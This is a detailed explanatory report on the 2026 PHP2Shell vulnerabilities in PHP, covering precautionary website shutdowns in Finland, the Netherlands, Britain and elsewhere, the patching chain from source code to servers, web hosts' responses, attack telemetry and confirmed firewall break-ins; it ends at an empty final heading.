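*Code at the centre of cyber alert seen on more than 40%* (McGauran, 2026) reported on 27 October that PHP was visible on more than 40% of the British council websites surveyed the week before. Those councils had to check for the flaws, but many may have patched their sites without closing them, so later reports about councils can make the closures seem more widespread than they were. The true share that uses PHP could also be higher, because a site can hide the language it runs on.

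The BBC is a less certain case. *Finska ugasila državne internetske stranice zbog sigurnosnih propusta, problemi i na BBC-ju* (Novak, 2026) mentions problems at the BBC on Wednesday, and McElroy counts it among the organisations that hurried to protect their services. It is unclear which services closed or for how long. The BBC published its own report on the worldwide closures, and Graphic Online in Ghana used the same headline, *Websites taken down worldwide as critical cyber-security update issued* (2026). A Taiwanese article was already quoting the BBC report at 05:20 British time on Thursday, so at least part of the BBC's news site must have been working by then.

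### Wikimedia

Wikipedia runs on MediaWiki, a program written in PHP, so the flaws affected one of the most visited websites in the world. The Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, said that all its PHP-based systems were affected but that the problem was not specific to its software. It told the BBC that it had taken several other systems offline as a precaution until it could patch them safely. *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* (阿利恩 Alion, 2026), a Taiwanese article, reports both statements and adds that some users could not reach some of Wikipedia's content for a time on 21 October.

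The Foundation said the closures covered many "supporting services", according to EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026). It warned that Toolforge and Cloud VPS, two services it provides for volunteer developers, might take longer to return because the people running them had to make their own changes. Editors depend on some of the programs volunteers run there, such as bots that undo vandalism, so Wikipedia could have been harder to maintain for a while, even if anyone could still read and edit it.

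At 15:35 UTC, about two hours after the patch came out, the outage-tracking site Downdetector had 3,195 reports of trouble with Wikipedia from users in the United States. Of these, 92% were about the website and 7% about the app. Some people posted an error code, "a607b0e", which the Foundation did not explain.

The timing suggests that installing the patch caused the trouble and that the Foundation had not deliberately closed Wikipedia. But the Foundation did not connect the reports with its maintenance, and the overlap could be a coincidence. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how many people lost access. Only a tiny share of Wikipedia's readers would go to Downdetector, and on a day full of news about outages, more people than usual might have reported a page that was merely slow.

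The Foundation's status page marked the maintenance as complete at 00:30 UTC on 22 October, almost 11 hours after the patch, and listed reading and editing as operational. Either may have failed at times before then, but the reports fit short or partial interruptions better than a shutdown of the whole encyclopedia. Headlines that listed Wikipedia among the closed websites were therefore somewhat misleading.

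### Other countries

Pereira names France and Denmark as other countries where operators took websites or services offline. One of the French operators was the CNIL, the country's data protection authority. Greig links to its announcement as an example of a government body closing a site before the patch was available. The Dutch data protection authority did the same. It is unclear which Danish sites closed.

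Greig also reports that large companies and organisations took services offline while they dealt with the flaws. He names Nintendo and links to posts by Charité, a university hospital in Berlin, and the OBS Project, which makes free software for recording and streaming video that people can still use when the project's website is down.

Nintendo is the best-documented case in Asia, although it is unclear what the company closed. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, urged people to check whether their websites ran on PHP and to be ready to install a fix. Her advice was unusually technical for a head of government, and it probably reached people who would never read a security agency's warning, such as small-business owners whose sites an outside firm had built years earlier.

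Australia's cyber security agency also issued a warning, but it is unclear whether any Australian site closed. Operators there had reason to consider closing, because the patch didn't arrive until 00:40 on Thursday, Sydney time, which left them without a fix for all of Wednesday's working day.

In North America, the clearest cases are Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, a digital library that also keeps old copies of web pages. Pereira describes the Archive's closure as brief. DeviantArt, a site where artists share their work, told visitors it was temporarily down for maintenance but gave no reason. Many articles about the flaws mentioned cases like this, but the table leaves DeviantArt out because a maintenance notice on 21 October is not enough to show that PHP was the cause.

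### Closing everything, closing some services or filtering

Valtori came closest to closing everything, restricting traffic before it reached the government's systems. This is an important advantage when an organisation doesn't know exactly where it uses PHP. Joviane Jardim of Detectify told Greig that the risk was in forgotten systems, such as an old marketing site or a device with PHP built in. A block on all incoming traffic protects these too, and staff can set it up before they finish listing the systems that use PHP.

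However, such a block can also cut off services that do not use PHP. Before reopening, staff still have to make the list they skipped at the start, then patch and test whatever is on it. Parts of the Finnish government's website still worked on Wednesday during Valtori's shutdown, but the shutdown was broad enough to take days to reverse.

Wikimedia closed its supporting services and kept its main one running. This approach requires a good knowledge of one's own systems and engineers who are available to watch whatever stays online. Wikimedia could also accept some risks more easily than Valtori, because nearly everything on Wikipedia is public. But its servers also hold passwords and email addresses, and an attacker who controlled those servers might have been able to change what millions of people read. It is unclear how the Foundation protected Wikipedia in the hours before the patch.

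An operator could also leave a site fully open behind a filter. Cloudflare's rules against the attacks had been running for almost seven hours when Valtori began its shutdown, so sites behind Cloudflare had some protection throughout the European working day. But according to Novak, Cloudflare's director said the company was seeing the first attacks and adapting its protection as new methods appeared. If so, its early-morning rules probably did not stop every possible attack.

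It is hard to say which organisations relied on filters alone, because organisations announce closures but seldom announce that they have stayed open. News coverage therefore makes closing look more common than it was. Most PHP sites stayed up on 21 October.

The outcomes don't show which approach was safest. Officials in Finland and Britain reported no break-ins, but this doesn't prove that the shutdowns prevented any, because watchTowr had seen only unsuccessful attacks on 21 October. The approaches clearly differed in the disruption they caused. Wikimedia's readers lost access to some pages for a while, whereas Finns had to wait up to two days for some public services.

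Valtori's block was still a reasonable choice for the first afternoon, even though Wikimedia responded differently. People cannot change the data in a population register after a theft the way they can change a stolen password, and Valtori had to decide on Wednesday without knowing how dangerous the flaws were. The later delays are more open to criticism. If Valtori had known in advance which services used PHP and which ones people needed most, it could probably have closed fewer and reopened them sooner.

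### How many sites closed worldwide?

Several totals were in circulation within a day, and none came with an explanation of how anyone had counted.

| Source | Total | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| TechRadar | "Scores" of sites | A list of cases that its reporter could find |
| Greig | "Hundreds" of sites | Unclear |
| IrishCentral | "Thousands" of sites | Unclear |
| Life.ru | 14 countries with closed government sites | Unclear |

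The lowest figure has the clearest origin. It comes from TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?*, which collected as many affected sites as it could find, with their operators' reasons where possible. This method covers famous names well but misses nearly every small organisation. The highest figure, "thousands", is in the headline of IrishCentral's *Fears of ‘wider’ cyberattack as ‘critical flaw’ forces thousands of websites* (2026), published on 22 October. Greig used "hundreds" in two articles on the day itself.

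"Hundreds" is plausible. The Dutch supplier NotuBiz alone closed the council portals of more than 100 local governments. Adding the 14 Dutch hospital organisations whose websites were down, the 13 safety regions and the 32 British government sites gives about 160. This total excludes the Scottish councils and health boards, and everything in Finland, where Valtori never published a list. However, it counts each NotuBiz portal separately, and counting them as one closure would give a much smaller number.

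"Thousands" may well be true too, since small firms' site closures seldom make the news and a single hosting company could have switched off many customers' sites at once. But nobody has published a count that confirms it.

The network measurements that appeared that week do not show how many sites closed. Greig cites an analysis in which VirusTotal, a service that checks files and web addresses for malicious content, identified 5.1 million IP addresses (the numbers that locate machines on the internet) as running PHP. At least 758,000 of them disclosed an unsupported version, and 85,000 had the latest releases from before the emergency patch. Greig notes that these figures describe how much PHP is reachable from the internet, not how many systems were vulnerable.

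Pereira cites a count by Censys, a company that scans the internet. About 1.5 million of the 2.6 million servers it analysed, or 58%, reported a PHP version with no available patch, compared with about 15% of VirusTotal's addresses. The percentages probably differ so much because many servers hide their PHP version. VirusTotal's total seems to include these servers, whereas Censys may have analysed only those that reported a version. Neither figure converts easily into a number of websites, because one address can serve hundreds of small sites and a large site can use many addresses.

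Counting the closures would have required visiting the same large sample of websites before, during and after 21 October. Some cases would still have been hard to classify. A site that replaced its pages with a fixed message still responds, so a simple scan would record it as online. A block like Valtori's looks much the same from outside as a broken connection. A site that returned errors on Wednesday evening might have closed as a precaution, or its administrator might have made a mistake while installing the patch. Researchers could resolve some of these cases by reading the sites' messages, but only if they had saved the messages at the time. W3Techs visits a typical site only about once a month, so its surveys would have missed almost every closure that lasted an afternoon.

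## Web hosts, small businesses and the work of patching

The PHP team released the patched source code at 13:40 UTC on 21 October, but someone had to compile it into a working program before it could protect any website. Some services were back within two hours, while many restaurants, shops and tradespeople in the Netherlands still had no website the next morning.

### From source code to a running server

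| Step | Who acts | When (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Write the fix and release the source code | PHP's developers | 11 August to 21 October, 13:40 |
| Compile it into packages | Linux distributions and volunteers | Ubuntu's packages were out by about 15:26 on 21 October |
| Build container images | Docker Hub's maintainers, Chainguard and others | Chainguard's came out at 07:41 on 21 October; others unclear |
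| Install the package or image | The web host or the site's operator | Within hours for some, weeks for others |
| Restart PHP | The web host or the site's operator | Straight after installing, unless someone forgets |

A package is a compiled program with instructions for installing it, so an administrator can update a server with a single command. Ubuntu and other distributions had the fix in advance. Ubuntu had just published its packages when Krebs on Security posted at 11:26 a.m. New York time, less than two hours after the PHP release. It is unclear exactly when Debian and Red Hat published theirs.

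Sites that run in containers get PHP as part of an image, so the image's maintainers have to build a new one to update PHP. Companies that base their images on Docker Hub's official ones had to wait for the updated official images before they could rebuild their own.

A well-prepared operator could do all of this quickly. A care manager told *NRC* that Medimo, the medication system for nursing homes, was back online at 17:41 Dutch time, two hours after the PHP team released the source code (Lahousse, 2026, *Websites uit voorzorg offline door lek in PHP*).

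### Ondřej Surý's packages

Many administrators of Debian and Ubuntu servers install PHP from a collection that Ondřej Surý, a Czech programmer, maintains as a volunteer, instead of using the distribution's own packages. Each release of a distribution usually carries one version of PHP, and a site may need a newer or older one. In his paid job at the nonprofit Internet Systems Consortium, Surý directs engineering work on the domain name system, which translates domain names into IP addresses.

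Surý has packaged PHP since version 5, and his collection is called ppa:ondrej/php. Moren (2026), in *The one guy who manages most of PHP distribution is a volunteer*, recalls noticing its surprisingly personal name while managing his own server. According to EconoTimes, Surý told *The Atlantic* that "if I was not available, it would take more time", and that some administrators would not have known how to compile PHP themselves.

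Surý, the distributions and the makers of container images all delivered the fix. iROZHLAS.cz (2026), the news site of Czech Radio, reported that the BBC had called Surý the man who saved the internet, which is an exaggeration. His own description is more modest and probably about right.

The Remi repository, another volunteer collection, supplies PHP to Red Hat and related systems. The PHP team warned that it would have no updates on 21 October. Barnes relays the team's advice to switch to the distribution's packages or build PHP from source. The distribution might have carried a different version of PHP from the one a site was using, so an administrator who switched might also have had to fix the application, with little time for testing. Surý's users would have faced the same choice if he had been unavailable that Wednesday.

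### Getting one site back online

The command that installs the patch takes a few minutes at most. Operators spent much of the day on other questions. According to InfoQ, these were whether they ran PHP, where to get the package and how to tell that it had arrived.

Suppose a bicycle shop runs a WordPress site on its own server, which the owner's nephew looks after, and he took the site offline on Wednesday morning.

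He first has to find every copy of PHP. WordPress shows the version it runs on under Tools > Site Health > Info > Server, but only for that site. A booking system on the same machine may use another version. Every installation that answered web requests needed the patch, however the server ran PHP.

The shop may also own devices that run PHP, and these could remain vulnerable after the nephew restored the website on Wednesday evening. Palo Alto Networks confirmed that its firewall software was vulnerable and expected updates between 26 and 30 October, according to Lahousse. QNAP, which makes storage boxes that small offices often use for backups, had no fixed versions by 23 October and advised owners to disconnect the boxes from the internet until it did.

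Next, he needs the right package. The PHP project fixed each of its four supported series separately:

| If the site runs | Version that fixed PHP2Shell on 21 October |
|---|---|
| PHP 8.5 | 8.5.12 |
| PHP 8.4 | 8.4.27 |
| PHP 8.3 | 8.3.36 |
| PHP 8.2 | 8.2.35 |

Staying in the same series is normally safest, because a newer one can change how the language behaves. However, these four versions are no longer enough. *PHP Releases Critical Security Patches* (Gonzales, 2026) reports new updates for all four series on 19 November, which Arghire attributes partly to the incomplete PHP2Shell fix.

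After installing the package, the nephew must restart PHP, because a worker that started before the update keeps running the old program from memory. *PHP2Shell Patch Checklist* (Shocm, 2026) describes this as the step people forget, especially for anything other than PHP-FPM, such as a queue worker, which runs PHP in the background to send emails or process orders. Restarting a container starts the same old image again, so the operator has to fetch or build a new image first.

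He then has to confirm which version of PHP the website is using. A version check from the command line may report a different copy, so the Site Health page is the better check. If the distribution has patched an older version, the number shown there can still look vulnerable, so he may have to compare the package with the distribution's security notice.

The shop also needs to know whether someone got in before the site closed. Wiz's researchers expected attackers to use the flaws to plant web shells, which are hidden pages for controlling a site remotely. The nephew can look for PHP files he did not put there, unfamiliar administrator accounts and odd requests in the server's logs. An attack that only reads the worker's memory leaves no such files. If he has any reason to suspect one, he should change the database password and the keys for services such as online payment.

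He should reopen the site only after that. The whole process takes perhaps an evening for one small shop, but an organisation with hundreds of sites probably spends most of its time on the first step and the testing at the end.

### Sites on unsupported versions

If the bicycle shop's site ran PHP 8.1 or older, the nephew had no ordinary update to install. His best long-term option was to upgrade to a supported version, but that might break an old theme or plug-in, which he would have to repair or replace before reopening the site.

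PHP 8.2 was a poor choice for anyone who had to upgrade from an older version. Cisco Talos' *Two critical RCEs in PHP core* (2026) advises users of old versions to update to 8.2 or later, but notes that security support for 8.2 ends on 31 December 2026. A firm that upgraded to 8.2 on the day of the patch would have had to upgrade again within about ten weeks to stay supported.

He could also look for a fix from outside the PHP project. Some Linux distributions and specialised companies continue to patch old versions, often for a fee. If the shop's server already had PHP from one of these suppliers, the update could be as easy as for a supported version, so he had reason to check before starting a difficult upgrade.

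The PHP security team's source code fixes for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 were meant for people without such a supplier. Using one means compiling PHP and any extensions the site needs, then doing it again for the next flaw. Few small firms could do this, but their hosts could. One such host was Upsun, which runs applications for software developers. Upsun's *Critical PHP security patches* (2026) promised updates for the supported versions first, then for these three.

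Anyone on PHP 7.3 or older had even fewer options, because the PHP team published no fix for those versions. Without a supplier, the nephew would have had to upgrade, adapt the fix himself or leave the site offline. He could also have put it back online unpatched, as some operators presumably did.

### Firewalls and temporary settings

Cloudflare's firewall rules had been running since 3:02 UTC on 21 October. They were on by default, so the customers they covered did not have to know about the flaws or change a setting.

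In *Cloudflare deploys protections against php2shell vulnerability*, Cloudflare (2026) explains that the rules use signals from both requests and responses. Checking requests can stop an attack before it reaches PHP. The attack that reads a worker's memory has to send the stolen data back through Cloudflare, so the firewall may still notice passwords or other memory contents in the response even if it did not recognise the request.

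Attackers may also get past such rules without a new form of attack. An attacker who knows the server's own address may be able to send requests directly to it, bypassing Cloudflare, unless the operator has blocked such requests. A firewall also cannot remove someone who broke in earlier. EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026) stresses that operators still had to install a patched version of PHP.

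On 27 October, Cloudflare invited researchers to try to get past its PHP rules (Cloudflare, 2026, *Introducing the Cloudflare PHP Capture the Flag challenge*). The contest was part of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. This was a sensible way to test the rules, and it suggests that Cloudflare did not assume they were complete. It is unclear whether anyone succeeded.

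Operators who had to stay online without the patch could also change PHP's settings. The PHP team recommended removing the memory limit, switching off upload tracking and limiting the size of each request to 8 megabytes for sites without file uploads and 32 for sites with them. It also recommended limiting the number of form fields and how deeply a visitor could nest data inside other data. Smaller, simpler requests give an attacker fewer ways to control how the worker fills its memory.

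These settings were easy to get wrong. PHP sets up upload tracking while it is still reading the request, so switching it off in the application's code comes too late. The operator had to put the setting in the server's configuration and restart every worker. Hiding PHP's error messages from visitors did not help, because the error still happened.

With PHP's own memory limit gone, an administrator might use the operating system to limit each worker's memory instead. That precaution could help an attacker, because some of these limits make the worker's requests for more memory fail instead of stopping the worker, and a failed request at the wrong moment triggers the flaw.

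### What web hosts did for their customers

Most small firms do not have their own server or anyone to maintain one. They rent space from a web host, which installs PHP and decides when to update it. The hosts' announcements show how much their customers' experiences differed that day.

| Service | What the host announced | What customers had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Laravel Cloud | Automatic patching | Nothing |
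| Laravel Vapor | Automatic redeployment of applications on PHP 8 | Move any PHP 7 applications to PHP 8 |
| Laravel Forge | An update in its control panel | Start the update, or switch the server off |
| Upsun | Automatic redeployment of applications on PHP 7.4 or later | Nothing |
| Mijndomein | Its own and its customers' sites temporarily offline | Wait |

The first three services belong to Laravel, which makes a popular framework for writing PHP applications. Its Forge customers manage their own servers through Laravel's control panel, so they were responsible for updating them. Laravel advised them to power down any server they could not update, which was stricter than the agencies' advice to consider disconnecting it.

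WordPress published its advice at 13:44 UTC, minutes after the patch. Site owners may have expected a WordPress update, because security warnings about their sites usually concern WordPress or a plug-in. WordPress' *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026) explained that no WordPress update was needed or planned and told owners to check with their host. It advised owners who managed their own hosting and ran a PHP version older than 8.2 to consider going offline. This suggestion did not cover owners on shared hosting, who cannot switch off the server but could have asked their host which PHP version they were on.

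Hosts may have had a second update to deal with on 21 October. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, had announced a security release for that day without giving a time. Redmond reported the evening before that Laravel planned to include both fixes in its images. None of the reported shutdowns has a known link to Node.js. A small outage during that update could have gone unnoticed among the others, but PHP is enough to explain the shutdowns.

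### Small Dutch firms on Thursday morning

At 09:42 on Thursday 22 October, 18 hours after the patch, the ANP story *Veel websites lokale bedrijven nog offline na PHP-kwetsbaarheden* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reported that many local businesses' websites were still offline. It mentioned restaurants, motorcycle dealers, painters and clothes shops, but gave no total.

Some larger companies had recovered by then. The film rental service Pathé Thuis was back on Wednesday evening. The app of Schiphol, the airport near Amsterdam, had shown no current flight information on Wednesday but seemed to be fully working again. The website and online services of the supermarket chain Hoogvliet were back too. But the site of MotoPort, a national chain of motorcycle shops, was still unreachable, with a notice that gave a worldwide security problem in PHP as the cause.

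ANP wrote that companies had taken their own websites offline, but for some small firms, the host had made that decision. The Dutch host Mijndomein posted a notice at 11:14 on Wednesday, hours before the patch, saying that its own websites and those of its customers were temporarily offline. A reporter could not easily tell from outside whether a business or its host had taken a site down, and it is unclear which was more common.

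Mijndomein closed only some of its services. Customers' email kept working, as did sites made with its website builder or web shop product. Its webmail was offline, so customers who read their email in a browser could not reach it, while those who used a mail program probably noticed no difference. The control panel where customers manage their accounts was also down, so they probably could not post a notice on their sites or change anything else there until Mijndomein restored it.

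Other small firms evidently decided for themselves what to do, or at least had to find out. The current affairs programme EenVandaag received many questions, including some about small businesses with their own websites. In EenVandaag's *Moet je je als gewone internetgebruiker zorgen maken om PHP-lek?* (2026), the security expert Harm Teunis reassured ordinary internet users that the flaws were not their problem. Owners of business websites had more reason to worry, because someone had to install the patch and they might not know who.

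This may be why so many small sites were still down on Thursday, though ANP gave no reasons. A painter might have paid a designer for a website in 2019 and not spoken to them since. If the site used an old version of PHP, the host could not update PHP without risking an error page, and nobody was available to repair the code. In other cases, a host may have had thousands of sites to restart.

There is also little information about when sites came back. Digitaal Dagblad BV, a small company that publishes local news sites including Dagblad010, had its sites back by late Wednesday evening. It is unclear when the sites of MotoPort, Mijndomein's customers, or the restaurants and painters returned.

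There are no reports of how much money any of these firms lost, but small losses seldom make the news. The losses probably varied a great deal. A painter's customers can look at photos of his work a day later, whereas a restaurant that takes reservations only through its website may have had empty tables on Wednesday evening. A web shop loses every order that a customer places elsewhere. Hoogvliet warned that emails about online orders might arrive late while its systems were starting up, so some customers could be confused even after a company was back online.

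Many Dutch sites that were online may have been in more danger than the closed ones. According to Lahousse, the broadcaster NOS counted about 145,000 Dutch websites that were possibly still vulnerable two days after the patch. As with BNR's count of municipal sites, nobody can confirm this number from outside.

The problem also predates PHP2Shell. Van der Ceelen (2026) reports in *Mkb-websites lopen risico door verouderde software* that the web agency Bureau Imago found outdated software on 30.5% of the Dutch small-business sites it examined. The agency also warned that hundreds of thousands of sites would soon stop getting security updates for their version of PHP, presumably because support for 8.2 was about to end. Web agencies earn money by modernising old websites, so Bureau Imago has an interest in such findings, but they are consistent with W3Techs' measurements of PHP sites in general.

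### Will half of all PHP systems stay vulnerable?

Cisco Talos published the best-known forecast about the patching 90 minutes after the patch was released. Its analysts wrote that about 50% of PHP systems "will not receive a patch". They called this an initial estimate from open-source intelligence, meaning publicly available information such as internet scans. They did not describe their sample or counting method.

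The estimate appears to count systems running PHP 8.1 or older. Talos gave it right after noting that these versions were no longer supported, and told people using them that there was no patch. This was too strong, because the PHP team had published its fixes for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, and some distributions patch old versions themselves. The figure is therefore better evidence of how many systems could not get a normal update from the PHP project than of how many would stay vulnerable permanently.

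The 50% figure may even understate the share of old versions. The security company Mallory found that about three in four PHP services that disclose their version run 8.1 or older. Cran (2026), in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*, adds that Mallory at first undercounted them because of how Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, matches version numbers. But careful administrators often hide the version, so servers that disclose it probably run older software than average. Censys's 58% may be skewed in the same way.

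Some owners will upgrade these systems, and others will close sites that nobody needs. A site its owner has forgotten will probably stay as it is until the host shuts it down or an attacker finds it. Wiz's researchers expected organisations to struggle with the patching for some time, and compared it with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a component that many Java programs use.

Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* is a better way to follow patching than a forecast from the first afternoon. It looks for services that earlier scans found running a vulnerable version and records the day a scan first detects them running a fixed one. Like the other counts, it relies on the version number that a server reports.

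## Attacks on PHP servers and the later flaws

By the end of October, attackers had sent millions of requests aimed at the two flaws, but researchers had traced break-ins on only about 25 servers at real organisations to these flaws. These servers were firewall products from a single company, not websites.

Early reports often mixed up scans, attempts and break-ins. A scan only looks for servers that might be vulnerable. In an attempt, the attacker sends an attack, which may fail. It becomes a break-in only if the attacker gets control of the server or takes data from it.

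### Attempts before the patch

Amazon operates MadPot, a network of decoy servers that record what attackers send them. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that MadPot recorded its earliest attempt on 17 October, during the embargo. The attempt came through a commercial anonymising network. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, wrote that it was unclear how the attacker had learned of the flaws.

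Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, suggests that highly skilled attackers either stole the details or found the bugs themselves. Both are plausible, because many people at software vendors knew of the flaws by mid-October, and Chainguard said it found one in only one night with an AI model. Amazon does not know whether the attempt would have worked on a real server.

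More probes reached MadPot in the hours before the release. They differed enough in content and origin that Amazon suspected more than one attacker.

GreyNoise, another company with decoy servers, first recorded related activity at 08:36 UTC on 21 October, five hours before the patch. According to GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), the program responsible used the name "php2shell-scan". A criminal trying to avoid notice would be unlikely to use that name, so the program may have belonged to a researcher. The activity began less than an hour after Chainguard published its patched images, but looking for PHP servers doesn't require studying a patch. GreyNoise's count starts on 21 October, so it can't be used to check Amazon's finding about the 17th.

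Cloudflare had a wider view because its network carries traffic for so many websites. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that it had seen "thousands of attempts" in the ten hours before the announcement. That period began soon after Cloudflare switched on its rules against the attacks, so the figure gives little idea of what happened earlier.

### Millions of attempts after the patch

Cloudflare had counted tens of thousands of attacks within 45 minutes of the flaws becoming public, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by late Wednesday. Amazon saw new exploits appear within hours of the patch, and attackers tried them on its decoys almost immediately.

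Smaller totals came from Wordfence, a firewall for WordPress sites, and the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab, which watches decoy servers and unused internet addresses. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports the lab's figures.

| Observer | Where it looked | What it counted | Up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Traffic to its customers' sites | Millions of attempts | Late 21 October |
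| Wordfence | More than 5 million WordPress sites | Over 74,000 blocked attempts and probes | 22 October |
| Delft lab | Decoys and unused addresses | Over 50,000 requests | Morning of 26 October |
| GreyNoise | Decoys | 209,276 attempts and 30,163 scans | 28 October |

These totals are not comparable, because one attack can take several requests and each observer decides what to count as an attempt. They are also a poor guide to the number of attackers. GreyNoise counted only 414 attacking addresses, or about 500 attempts each, and one person can use many addresses.

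Attackers remained active after the first day, and the Delft lab recorded its busiest hour, with more than 5,100 requests, on the morning of 26 October. By then, 171 of the more than 600 addresses it was watching had moved from probing to sending code for the server to run. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs thought this meant that someone probably "has something that they think is working".

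On 22 October, Wordfence knew of no confirmed break-in at any of its sites. Four days later, Jake Knott of watchTowr said firmly that attackers could not, for now, break into PHP servers reliably and indiscriminately, which he said was what mattered.

### Attacks that worked on decoys

Adel Karimi, who works at the AI company Perplexity, had proof by 26 October that some attacks had succeeded. Requests to his unpatched decoy servers had opened a command line 35 times, and he could match each command line to the request that opened it.

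Karimi had deliberately made the attack easier by giving the server only one worker, so everything an attacker sent reached the same piece of memory. As he pointed out himself, an ordinary server spreads requests over several workers, and the attacker can't easily choose between them.

GreyNoise recorded the first two successful attacks on its decoy servers on the morning of 28 October, about 90 minutes apart and from the same address. The attacker made the decoy contact a machine the attacker controlled and then wait five seconds, which looks like a test. By the next day, the count had risen to at least six, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). The article calls these successful exploitations without mentioning decoys, but GreyNoise counts only sessions on its own vulnerable servers, so all six attacks hit decoys rather than real victims.

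The security company Trail of Bits had a much better exploit, which it kept private. Its chief executive, Dan Guido, called it "production-grade". He said it worked on busy servers with standard settings and several workers, under both mod_php and PHP-FPM, and gave the attacker full control of the machine. So although the attack was difficult, a skilled team could make it reliable within days of the patch.

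### Early reports of break-ins

On Thursday 22 October, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre said it had received the first signs of successful hacks from its international network and was still checking whether they were accurate. There was no sign that anyone had abused the flaws on Dutch sites. *Cyber security centre warns PHP hacking situation could worsen* (Gore-Langton, 2026) relays the statement from the newspaper *de Volkskrant*. It is unclear what became of the reports. On Friday, the centre considered large-scale abuse less likely than it had first thought.

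The Dutch data protection authority said the same Thursday that it had received no reports of data breaches linked to the flaws. This was only mildly reassuring, because the authority's website was offline for most of that day and the 72-hour deadline for reporting a newly discovered breach had not yet passed.

On 23 October, Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, said attackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government agency and within two hours had reached password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords) and the secrets behind two-step logins. The attackers' commands seemed to come from an AI agent, because they produced output formatted for a program to read.

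Two days later, Unit 42 withdrew part of this. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) quotes Unit 42's explanation that its researchers assumed the attackers had used the new flaws because the agency had a vulnerable PHP application. They could not confirm it. Unit 42 retracted only its account of how the attackers got in, and the agency still had a serious break-in that week. Other investigators could easily make the same mistake, since many servers with PHP also have other weaknesses.

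The security company CYFIRMA reported a quieter campaign, which it linked with moderate confidence to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group. The operator was scanning 216 unpatched or partly protected servers in Asia, the Middle East, Australia, the United States and the EU, including servers that belonged to governments, banks and airports. The scans were slow and came from 21 hacked machines, which the operator abandoned as soon as someone blocked them. CYFIRMA warned that ordinary alarms, which react to a large number of requests, would probably miss these scans. It described preparations for break-ins but no completed break-ins.

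### The firewall break-ins

The confirmed break-ins involved network firewalls, devices that control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Administrators manage Palo Alto Networks' firewalls through a web page that runs on PHP. They should normally keep this page off the public internet, but many had left it exposed. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks confirmed attackers were exploiting exposed pages.

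On 25 October, researchers at the security company Dream found files the attacker had left behind, including target lists and logs of successful attacks. The attacker had started with about 19,000 firewalls visible on the internet and cut the list to 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The attacker compromised 24 of these, mostly on 23 and 24 October. *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) reports that the total of 25 in Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) includes management servers as well as firewalls.

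PHP2Shell gave the attacker only limited rights on a firewall, so they combined it with a Linux flaw to get full control. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, they only left a web shell for later use. The other two seemed to belong to an environment affiliated with the US government. One of those crashed and never came back online. The attacker extracted login credentials and a list of the organisation's users and groups from this environment. Dream was less sure how much further the attacker got, but thought they probably still had access.

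Dream suspected a Chinese attacker because of the language, tools and AI models in the files. The attacker had installed Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool, and set up a hacking tool to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Dream had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit, though the style of about 40 scripts suggested that AI had helped with them.

Most of the evidence comes from one security company and the attacker's own logs, but Palo Alto Networks confirmed attacks on a small number of customers' firewalls, which makes the main claim credible. CISA declined to comment to Greig, and Dream did not explain how the two firewalls were connected to the government.

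The owners of these firewalls could have prevented the attack by taking the management page off the internet. Closing a website or patching quickly would not have helped, because the attack did not depend on a website and Palo Alto Networks' updates were not due until 26 October at the earliest, after most of the break-ins. Dream's timeline of the operation starts with preparations on 8 October, almost two weeks before the patch. If these preparations already involved PHP2Shell, this attacker knew of the flaws before the first attempt Amazon recorded. But the preparations may have been more general, such as setting up servers.

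Websites fared better than firewalls. According to *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026), researchers knew of no compromised WordPress site by 30 October, although more than 22.6 million exposed PHP installations were potentially vulnerable. One reason may be that firewalls of the same version all run the same software, so an attacker who has adapted the exploit to one can reuse it on the rest, whereas WordPress sites may differ in their PHP version, settings and plug-ins.

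It is unclear whether any organisation confirmed a break-in or stolen data in November, or whether any government published a total.

### The flaws of November

Another flaw, CVE-2026-115560, became public on 23 October, two days after the PHP2Shell patches. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) describes it as a remote code execution flaw in PHP's tracking of upload progress, which also contained one of Wiz's four bugs. The PHP team announced that a fix was coming and released new versions on 19 November.

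That release fixed seven critical flaws, including one caused by the incomplete PHP2Shell patch. That flaw may have been CVE-2026-115560, given the feature it affects and how soon it followed the patch. Like the October flaws, the seven could let an attacker crash a worker or run code with the worker's privileges, Arghire reports.

A server whose operator installed the October patch within an hour but then stopped checking for updates was therefore vulnerable again. Surveys that recorded such a server as fixed in October would also need correcting.

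CVE-2026-115560 was public for 27 days before the November release, compared with the wait of almost 23 hours in October. Few organisations could have stayed offline for 27 days, and it is unclear whether anyone closed a site because of the new flaw, either during that time or on the day of the release.

They also had less reason to. The October warning named neither the flaws nor the affected versions, whereas in November operators could read which feature was at fault. In October the PHP team had recommended temporarily switching off upload tracking, and anyone who had left it off was probably protected against CVE-2026-115560. Many operators had also just found out where they used PHP, so installing another update should have been quicker.

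### Did the shutdowns prevent mass hacking?

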